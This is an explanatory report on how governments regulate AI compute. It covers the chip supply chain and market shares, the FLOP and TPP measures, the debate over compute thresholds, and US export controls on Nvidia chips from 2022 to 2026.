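# AI infrastructure policy: how governments regulate chip makers, cloud providers and access to computing power

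## How computing power for AI is made, sold and rented

AI infrastructure policy consists of the laws, investigations and public programmes that governments use to influence who gets the computing power, or compute, that artificial intelligence needs. Training an AI model, which means adjusting its billions of internal numbers until it performs well, takes an enormous amount of compute over weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes a little compute for each answer but a great deal in total, because a popular model serves hundreds of millions of people. Almost all of this work happens on AI chips, processors built for the calculations AI models need. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

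Most organisations that build AI neither make these chips nor own many of them. A few companies design the chips, one company in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and a small group of very large firms buys most of the output and rents part of it out. These suppliers are a convenient point of control because there are few of them and no developer can do without what they sell, so governments act on them as well as on model developers. The US government restricts which countries and buyers can receive advanced chips, and China has measures of its own. Competition authorities have looked into Nvidia and the largest cloud providers, which rent out computing power in their data centres. Some governments also pay for computing power and share it out.

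The same small number of suppliers is a problem for smaller AI developers (start-ups, university groups and public bodies without large data centres of their own). They have to accept the prices and terms the suppliers set.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, and AMD, its main rival in GPUs, have no factories of their own. Both sell chips to outside customers. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, called TPUs and Trainium respectively, but mainly for their own data centres. The industry calls these custom chips ASICs, for application-specific integrated circuits. Several of the companies that develop them rely on Broadcom, a US chip firm that helps turn a customer's plans into something a factory can produce. For years, outsiders could use TPUs only by renting them from Google, but the market research firm TrendForce (2026) noted in January that Google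 was increasingly selling them to outside clients, including the AI developer Anthropic.

The design then goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' specifications. For advanced AI chips, this is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon discs called wafers, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced type. Each generation of the process is labelled in nanometres, with lower numbers for smaller, denser circuits. Capacity for the advanced generations is tight. Galen Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, reported in March that TSMC had raised its target for 3-nanometre production to 165,000 wafers a month, and its wafer prices by more than 5%. New factories take years to build, so spending more does not quickly increase supply.

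AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply data fast enough to keep the processor working. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.

A separate manufacturing step, called advanced packaging, joins the processor to its memory, and it can hold up production as easily as the supply of wafers can. The product sold as one chip is an assembly of several parts. Tom's Hardware's survey of custom chips, *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), described a Broadcom product that combines four computing dies (pieces of patterned silicon), one die for input and output, and six memory modules. Broadcom's packaging method allows up to twelve memory stacks. TSMC's method is called CoWoS, and Zeng put its target capacity at 125,000 wafers a month. SemiMedia reported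 that orders TSMC could not handle have gone to specialist packaging firms such as ASE and SPIL, and it carried a forecast that the industry's advanced packaging capacity would double in 2026.

Server makers then mount the packaged chips in racks with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Seminara and Fernandez (2026), also of IDC, found that contract manufacturers selling directly to customers received 53.2% of worldwide server revenue in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 10.0% for Dell and 9.3% for Super Micro. These figures cover all servers, not only those used for AI. Leading contract manufacturers include Foxconn, Wistron and Quanta, all Taiwanese. A chip has often crossed several borders and belonged to several companies before it is used.

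The chips are installed in data centres, which have to supply electricity, cooling and fast connections between thousands of chips. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *AI Chip Sales* that a whole AI data centre draws roughly twice the rated maximum power of the chips inside it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that its compute drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough to supply some 1.5 million average American homes.

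The supply of AI chips has grown very fast but still falls short of demand. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Epoch AI's Luke Emberson estimates that total AI chip capacity has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022. Growth in new supply has slowed recently. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), updated in November, reports that chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand continues to exceed supply. This shortage lets sellers decide which customers to supply first, and small buyers have less to offer them than large ones.

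### Owning chips, renting them, or paying for a model

A developer can get compute by buying chips, by renting them, or by paying to use a model that runs on somebody else's.

Owning chips gives the most control, because the owner decides what runs, when and for how long, and nobody else can withdraw access. Owning also takes the most money up front. At an illustrative price of $30,000 a chip, a thousand chips cost $30 million before counting servers, networking, a building or electricity. Most companies that own AI chips on a large scale are hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centres. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the main hyperscalers that also sell cloud services. Meta also owns a huge fleet, but has kept it for its own use.

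Renting chips from a cloud provider spreads the cost, and customers can use the chips over a network, even from another continent. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a paper on cloud providers' role in regulation, gives two reasons why developers rent: the large upfront cost of the infrastructure and economies of scale in running it. The customer still decides what the chips do, and can train a new model from scratch. Providers include the hyperscalers and neoclouds, which are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out AI chips.

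Large AI developers rent computing power too. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent most of it from companies including Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Their contracts are larger than a start-up's, which gives them more bargaining power.

Paying to use a finished model is the cheapest way to get access to AI computing power. The customer's software sends a question to the model through an interface, usually called an API (application programming interface), and receives an answer. The price normally depends on the amount of text. The customer doesn't manage any chips and usually cannot inspect or copy the model. A company building an assistant for lawyers might never need more than this. A university group studying how training shapes a model's behaviour would find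 it close to useless, because the group could not change the model's training through the interface.

Some cases fall in between. A developer can rent chips to run an open-weight model, one whose trained internal numbers anyone can download. This avoids the cost of training and leaves the developer in control of the model. Some providers also let customers adjust a model through the interface. Heim and colleagues count a service as compute provision if customers can decide what to do with the hardware, and exclude services that only offer ready-made models.

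A rule about selling chips does not automatically apply to renting them, since a rented chip stays where it is, and a rule about renting chips may not cover a company that sells answers from a model. Many suppliers of computing power also compete with their customers. Google sells compute to Anthropic and competes with it in AI models. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, has begun renting out part of its capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google.

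### Measuring training runs and chips: FLOP and TPP

Rules about compute need a unit. The basic one is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. The term turns up in two different measurements, and confusing them is easy. A chip's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second. The size of a training run is a total, the number of FLOP from start to finish. The two are connected by a simple product:

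total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is always below one, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

The Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers (numbers stored in 16 binary digits). US policymakers have used a training run of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) as a threshold for the largest models. If a developer achieves 40% of the chip's peak speed, or roughly 396 trillion operations a second, a run of that size would take a single H100 about 250 billion seconds, or 8,000 years. It would take 29 days with 100,000 H100s and eight years with 1,000, which is too long for a smaller developer to attempt it.

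US export controls use a different measure, because an official at the border has to judge the chip and cannot know what the buyer will train. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it is working with. For the H100:

TPP = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

TPP multiplies speed by bit length because chips handle shorter numbers faster, at some cost in precision. On 8-bit numbers the H100 manages about 1,979 trillion operations a second, twice its 16-bit speed, and 1,979 × 8 again comes to about 15,800. Peak speed usually varies inversely with bit length, as Epoch AI points out in the notes to its sales data, so a chip gets much the same score whichever format its maker advertises. Marketing can still mislead, because Nvidia also publishes figures twice as high that assume the chip can skip over zeros in the data, a technique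 called sparsity. These figures do not count towards TPP. The main threshold that US officials adopted in October 2023 was a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's.

TPP measures a chip's rated speed. Two chips with the same TPP can perform very differently if one has slower memory, weaker connections to other chips or poorer software. For this reason, Epoch AI cautions that chips from the Chinese company Huawei, which had become China's leading source of AI computing power by rated speed, may not lead in the work they actually do. TPP also applies to a single chip, so it doesn't reflect how many chips a buyer has.

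Epoch AI compares fleets of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

### Who holds how much of each market

There is no official count of AI chips. The available figures come from research firms and measure different things. TrendForce's January forecast, which mentioned Google's TPU sales, breaks down AI server shipments. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) compares the revenue of foundries, which manufacture chips. Synergy Research Group is the usual source for cloud services, and its latest estimates appear in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing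 the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers who owns AI chips.

| Market | Shares | Date | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips (TrendForce) | GPUs 69.7%, custom chips 27.8% | Forecast for 2026, made in January 2026 | AI servers shipped, by type of chip |
| Chip manufacture (TrendForce) | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC (China) 5.4% | April to June 2026 | Foundry revenue from chips of all kinds |
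| Cloud services (Haranas) | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | July to September 2026 | Business spending on cloud infrastructure, for AI or anything else |
| Ownership of AI compute (Epoch AI) | Five US hyperscalers over 70%, Chinese companies about 5% | End of 2025 | Computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years |

The 69.7% figure for AI chips is the hardest to interpret. It includes servers with AMD's GPUs, so Nvidia's share is somewhat smaller. But it counts servers and ignores price, and Nvidia's chips are expensive, so its share of revenue is probably higher. Nvidia's share also depends on how the market is defined. In 2024, ThePrint put it at about 80% of the AI chip market with the chips that cloud companies make for themselves included, and nearly 100% without them. A competition authority has to decide whether to count those chips before it can assess dominance.

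Custom chips are gaining share, though unevenly. In March, TrendForce (2026) expected them to be in nearly 40% of AI servers by 2030. A few weeks later, TrendForce's *Server Market Bulletin* (2026) trimmed its forecast for 2026 and put GPUs back above 70%, because Meta's own chip was delayed. In China, about 4 million chips were delivered in 2025. Nvidia's share fell to 55% and domestic makers' share reached 41%, according to IDC figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*.

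Estimates of chip manufacturing agree more closely. Counterpoint Research gave TSMC 73% of the foundry market in the first quarter of 2026, close to TrendForce's figure for the second. IDC's Zeng expects only 44% for the year, but of a much broader market that includes packaging and the chips some companies make in their own factories. All three estimates include phone chips and many other products. TSMC's position is stronger in advanced AI chips alone than in any of these broader markets, since Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all depend on it. A developer who switches from GPUs to TPUs changes chip designer but still has to wait for TSMC's manufacturing capacity.

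Amazon, Microsoft and Google together take 61% of cloud spending. They took 62% a year earlier, so share has mostly shifted among the three, with Amazon losing three percentage points and Google gaining three. Over that year the market grew 55%, to $168 billion for the quarter. Oracle and Alibaba have 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic 2% each. The figures, from Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase*, cover raw computing, software platforms and private clouds hosted by a provider, so they include a bank's storage of old records as well as a laboratory's GPU rentals. Anthropic owns hardly any hardware, so Synergy must be counting paid access to models as a cloud service.

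Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than cloud spending, and becoming more so. The five hyperscalers in Epoch AI's data (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter, some 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in its own TPUs. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling may be substantial, but Epoch AI doubts it involves the millions of chips needed to narrow the gap much.

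OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably use no more than about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.2 million for Anthropic and 0.6 million for xAI, each with a wide margin of error. A separate Epoch AI analysis put the three companies' total at probably under 4 million, out of roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. The rest has many uses, including Google's and Meta's own AI and the workloads of thousands of cloud customers. Smaller developers have difficulty getting this computing power on terms they can afford, from owners who have plenty of other uses for it.

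### What export controls and competition law allow governments to do

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, publishes a list of controlled items with technical descriptions. For AI chips, the description rests largely on total processing performance (TPP). A seller checks whether its product fits a description, and then whether the destination, buyer or intended use means that it needs an export licence, which is the government's permission to send that item. The seller applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. If the departments disagree, the application moves up through committees of more senior officials and can end with the president. BIS can approve, refuse, or approve with conditions, such as a limit on quantity or a ban on resale. For some destinations,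 it announces in advance that it will normally refuse. After the first sale, a distributor in a third country may need its own licence to send the chip onwards. The rules also cover many foreign products that depend on American technology or software, so a US licence requirement can apply to a chip that TSMC made in Taiwan. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Without a criminal trial, BIS can bar an offender from American exports and impose a civil penalty of $300,000 (a sum that rises with inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

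Competition authorities in the United States and the European Union must show that a company won or protected its position by unlawful means, or that a merger would harm competition. A large market share alone is not an offence. In the United States, the Justice Department must persuade a court, which can prohibit a practice, require a company to deal with rivals on stated terms, or break the company up. The Federal Trade Commission can also bring cases before its own administrative judge, subject to appeal. The European Commission decides cases itself, though companies can challenge its decisions in court. It can order a company to change its conduct, fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or accept binding promises instead. It can order a break-up only as a last resort. Unusually, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can also investigate a whole market and impose remedies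 without finding that anyone broke the law. Fines go into public budgets and do not directly help a start-up that is short of chips, but orders about conduct can, for instance by stopping a chip maker from favouring buyers who avoid its rivals, or a cloud provider from charging customers to leave.

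## The argument for regulating AI through its suppliers

Export controls and competition law apply to many industries. In February 2024, nineteen researchers published *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al.), a detailed case for using government power over suppliers to govern AI in particular. The paper compares the inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms, compute and the people who combine them. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that very few companies know how to make, so governments have a better chance of controlling chips.

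Most product regulation applies only once a product is on sale, which Sastry and colleagues thought would be too late for the most dangerous AI models. A single copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen chips to run, so regulators would struggle to find every copy once somebody had published or stolen it. One copy could also do damage far beyond the computer it runs on, for instance by designing a pathogen. Training a leading model is easier to notice because it takes thousands of chips.

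### Four properties of compute

The argument depends on four properties of compute: it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable, and made by a small number of firms.

Large AI data centres are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculated that 20,000 H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling. A building on that scale needs permits and a large power supply, and satellites can photograph it. But photographs do not show what the computers inside are doing, and most large data centres are used mainly for ordinary computing.

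Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. While one developer is using a chip's full capacity, no one else can use it. Ideas are harder to control, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, in the 1970s.

Officials can also count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections, but they have no comparable way to measure the talent in a research laboratory. The supply chain depends on a few companies, such as TSMC and ASML, which a newcomer would need many years and billions of dollars to replace.

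### Seeing, allocating and enforcing

Sastry and colleagues proposed using these properties for three purposes, which they called visibility, allocation and enforcement. They presented the specific mechanisms as ideas to explore and disagreed among themselves about which were desirable.

Visibility means knowing who is building what. Governments could require cloud providers to report very large jobs, or set up an international register of AI chips. The factory would give each chip an identifier, and every seller and reseller would report when it changed hands. If an inspector could not find a chip, the register would show who was last responsible for it. An operator can also often tell from network traffic whether a cluster is training a model or serving users, without reading anyone's files. A cluster that serves users constantly exchanges data with the internet, while one used for training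 mostly reads data stored nearby.

Allocation means influencing who gets compute. A government can give university researchers time on a public supercomputer, or reserve capacity for work on public health or climate. It could also try to slow or speed up AI development, or pool chips with other countries in a joint project. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that many economists would rather give recipients money than computing time, because they can spend money on whatever they need most.

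The simplest way to enforce the rules is for a cloud provider to cut off a customer who breaks them. Other ideas would need new chips, either with limited connections so that nobody could link too many together, or with controls that let a regulator restrict them remotely. Large training runs might also require several parties to agree before they could start.

### Cheaper training, and who gains from it

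The argument for regulating AI through its suppliers assumes that powerful models need a lot of compute. The amount needed for any given level of ability keeps falling as developers find better algorithms and better data. Researchers disagree widely about how fast this algorithmic efficiency improves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found improvements of 2 to 6 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, suggests the rate might be 60 times, based on the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given test score. Estimates of this kind rest on few models and on guesses about how much compute developers used. Epoch AI notes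 that the method occasionally produces absurd results, such as 30,000 times a year.

Even at the low estimates of efficiency growth, a fixed compute threshold would soon be out of date. If efficiency triples every year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^25 in just over two years. If it grows 60-fold a year, the same drop will take less than seven months. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their means of restraining AI, points out that regulators would have to keep lowering their thresholds until the rules covered clusters too small to monitor. If one consumer graphics card could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would no longer work.

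Cheaper training does not necessarily help small developers catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, described two effects that occur together. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. The performance effect lets every developer, including the largest, do more with the same budget. They wrote the relationship as:

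performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts money into operations, and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance, and improves with better algorithms.

Suppose that training a model to write reliable software initially costs $1 billion, and that this cost falls tenfold each year. A large developer spends $1 billion on each model, and a smaller one spends $10 million.

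| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the original software-writing model | $1 billion | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| What the large developer's model would have cost at the start | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| What the smaller developer's model would have cost at the start | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |

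After two years, the smaller developer can afford to train the original model. But by then the large developer can train one that would have cost $100 billion at the start, which keeps it ahead by a factor of 100.

In practice, the gap between large and smaller developers may well widen, because large developers also raise their spending and keep many of their algorithmic discoveries secret. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates of $4.6 million for training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. The gap closes only where better performance stops being useful. If a model that would have cost $5 billion at the start is as good as anyone needs, the large developer reaches that level within a year and the smaller one within three. Performance has already levelled off in reading handwritten digits. Software passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have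 improved it very little since.

There is also some evidence that a dollar's value grows faster for developers who spend more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scale. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the experiments, as Epoch AI describes them, a modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds, the table overstates the smaller developer's gains. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusions about large models extrapolate the trend to 10^23.

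A lead of a few years for large developers is useful to regulators, because new abilities, including dangerous ones, will usually appear first among a few companies whose suppliers are easy to identify. Pilz and colleagues suggest using the time before others catch up to test models and prepare defences. This approach works less well where attack is easier than defence, as it may be in biology, because a better model may not be able to undo the harm done by a weaker one.

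### Distillation and compute at run time

Distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, is one reason followers can catch up with little compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. Adapting an existing model can take even less, usually under 1% of the compute for the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A cloud provider hosting this work would see a small, ordinary job. But someone must first train the stronger model on a large cluster, so oversight through suppliers can still catch an ability when it first appears.

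Developers can also get better results by using more compute when a model runs. For example, the model might reason at length before answering, or write many answers and pick the best. This compute doesn't count towards the training total. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that AI uses about four times as much compute to run models as to train them, and recommends including run-time compute in any measure of a model's potential. But *Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses ways of governing AI at run time, warns that a rule based on the amount of run-time compute would also go out of date as run-time efficiency improves.

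Run-time use also makes compute harder to measure. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its computing power measured in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6 times. So the same rated speed provided about 1.8 times as much capacity to run agents as a year before. Officials can still count chips, but a count based on rated speed is a less reliable measure of what the chips can do than it used to be.

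This trend makes suppliers more important in another respect, because a popular service needs data centres every day, even after training has ended. A cloud provider that withdraws access to its chips can stop a service with millions of users, although it cannot stop someone from running a single copy of the model elsewhere.

### Training spread over distant sites

A training run is easiest to detect when it happens in one place. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two ways of spreading a run across locations that people often confuse in policy discussions. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several data centres. In decentralised training, many independent owners contribute chips over the internet, and no single organisation is in charge.

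Large companies already split training runs across several data centres, mainly because few places can supply enough electricity for the biggest clusters. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considered a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run. Each site would still draw at least 300 megawatts, which would make it easy to find, but a regulator would also need to know that the sites were working together.

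Decentralised training is harder to oversee. Normally, groups of chips exchange results after every small batch of data, which would take far too long over a home internet connection. Newer methods let each group run separately for up to 500 steps before the results are combined. A start-up called Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Contributors' computers on different continents ran for about 38 minutes between exchanges.

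Projects that train AI models over the internet are still small. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest had used about 1,000 times less compute than the biggest conventional runs. The compute used by these projects was growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading developers, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends lasted. Epoch AI doubts that they will. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have supplied about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. But a run spread across 10,000 participants might need six times as much compute for the same result.

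A more immediate problem is probably that a developer could split a training run among several cloud providers, keeping each part small enough to avoid attention. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. The new training methods make it easier, and no provider can detect it reliably from its own records. Providers would have to share information about their customers, which raises the privacy problem discussed below. Kryś and colleagues still expect compute and export controls to matter, because these methods change where the chips are without reducing the number needed.

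### More chip designers, the same main manufacturer

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at over 90%. Since then, custom chips have gained share, so a government that wants to influence chip designers has to deal with more of them. Most of these designers still rely on TSMC, and manufacturing is almost as concentrated as before.

China is the main exception, since its own chip makers now supply a large part of its market. Sastry and colleagues listed this kind of decoupling among the risks of their approach. A country that cannot buy chips abroad has a strong reason to make its own, and doing so weakens foreign governments' control over it.

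### The dispute over compute thresholds

Many proposals use a compute threshold to decide which models need scrutiny. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set one at 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, and its rules for developers of models above that threshold began to apply in August 2025.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that such thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Hooker noted that small models often beat much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that the most advanced language models have consistently been the ones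 trained with the most compute. Both points can be true. Hooker compared an older model with a newer one and counted parameters, not compute. A small model can use a great deal of compute if its developer trains it for long enough. A threshold can identify the leading models fairly well at any one time, but it will gradually pick out the wrong ones if nobody updates it.

Hooker also objected that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. She recommends a threshold that moves automatically with each year's models, together with an index that combines several measures of risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute as one tool among many, to be used alongside tests of what a model can do and possibly the number of its users. Compute has a great practical advantage over tests because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.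 A threshold that moved with each year's models would lose some of this advantage, since a developer might not know in advance whether it applied. EU law already allows some flexibility. A model that crosses 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

Some of Hooker's criticisms concern how to count the computing power used in training, which better drafting could settle. Some models consist of many specialised parts and use only a few of them for any given question, and the rules did not say whether to count the training of all the parts. The rules were also unclear about how to treat a model that one company trains and another improves.

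Specialised models are harder to regulate through compute. The US order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. Hooker noted that one model, xTrimoPGLM, had used six times that amount without any obvious increase in risk, and that a developer could avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. Some powerful specialised tools also need very little compute. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only 10^20 operations. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute is a poor guide to the risks of narrow models, so biological tools need some other form of oversight.

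### Privacy and the concentration of power

Monitoring what customers do with rented chips could expose personal data and trade secrets. A government database of who is training what would also attract spies. Sastry and colleagues responded that regulators should leave small users alone and collect as little as possible. Cloud providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. These records are enough to rule out a very large training run, but they reveal much less about what a large job is for. Sastry and colleagues hoped that cryptography would eventually let developers prove what they had run without disclosing the details, but this was still being researched when they wrote.

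The other fear is that control over compute would give too much power to governments and the few companies they work through. An official who decides who gets chips can reward allies and punish critics. Sastry and colleagues proposed legal safeguards and regular reviews of which technologies to control. They also pointed out that governments can spread compute more widely by giving it to researchers who could not otherwise afford it.

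Some developers would prefer to avoid the bottleneck. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents training on consumer hardware as a way for networks of smaller actors to build capable models. Kryś and colleagues also see a possible benefit, but they expect the largest companies to adopt any useful technique quickly and keep their advantage in expensive hardware.

Governments can't easily regulate AI through its suppliers without conflicting with competition policy. If competition authorities created a market with dozens of chip makers and hundreds of large cloud providers, smaller developers would have more choice, but governments would have many more companies to supervise.

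### What suppliers can do, and what only developers can

Chip makers know who bought their products, and cloud providers know who is renting chips, how many and for how long. These companies can report large concentrations of compute, refuse a sale, reserve capacity for researchers, or cut off a customer who breaks the law. They can do all this without understanding the customer's model, which makes them well suited to both restricting and widening access.

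Measuring the compute used to train a model doesn't show whether the model is safe. Hooker gives the example of two models trained with the same amount of compute, only one of which has had safety training. The developer has to test what the model can do, train it to refuse dangerous requests, and protect it from theft. If the developer offers the model through its own interface, it can also look for customers who are misusing it or collecting answers to train a copy.

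Stopping a harmful AI system may require both the cloud provider and the developer. The provider can switch off the computers, but may need the developer to identify which ones are running the model and whether copies exist elsewhere. If the developer has published the model's parameters, neither company can recall the copies that other people have downloaded. A cloud provider can still refuse to let customers run those copies at scale on its computers, but it has no control over copies on people's own machines.

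## US export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The American effort to keep advanced AI chips out of China is the biggest attempt so far to govern AI through its suppliers. It began in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips and of the machines for making them. Officials wanted to stop certain foreign armed forces and intelligence services, above all China's, from developing advanced AI. They expected these organizations to use it for military planning, autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens, according to the background section of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

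The rules have changed several times since, at first because Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just below the limits, and later because President Trump's second administration began to treat chip sales as something to bargain with.

### The 2022 limits and the chips made to fit them

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for export to China only if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called total processing performance (TPP) and its connections to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. Officials included the second condition because slow connections hold up large training runs.

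Nvidia's A100, then its main AI chip, narrowly met both conditions for control, which covered processing power and connection speed. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same processor with its connections slowed to 400 GB a second. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. Both were legal to sell, even though the H800 was far above the threshold for processing power. Good engineers could work around the slower connections. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, using software written to keep the chips computing while data moved between them.

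In October 2023, BIS dropped the condition about connections. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence, which caught the A800 and H800. BIS also added a second measure, performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

A chip's performance density is its total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area, counting only silicon made with advanced transistors. Without a density threshold, a manufacturer could avoid the controls by splitting a powerful design into smaller chips for the buyer to recombine. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of only 3,950 but the same density. Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Sellers had to report some weaker chips to BIS before exporting them, so that officials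 could object. These chips had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

The 2023 rule also extended licence requirements to many more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). They also applied anywhere in the world if the buyer had its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.

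Nvidia then designed the H20, which falls just under the thresholds of 2,400 for total processing performance (TPP) and 3.2 for performance density. Its peak speed of 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers gives it a TPP of 2,368, and its performance density is 2.9.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Link to other chips (GB per second) | Treatment for sale to China |
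|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 600 | Licence since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 400 | Licence since October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | 900 | Licence since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3,350 | 400 | Licence since October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 | Licence since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | 900 | Licence; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
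| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | 1,800 | Licence, normally refused |

### Why a chip with a low TPP can still run models well

The H20 has 15% of the H100's processing power but reads from its memory about 20% faster, so it is poor for training models and quite good for running finished ones.

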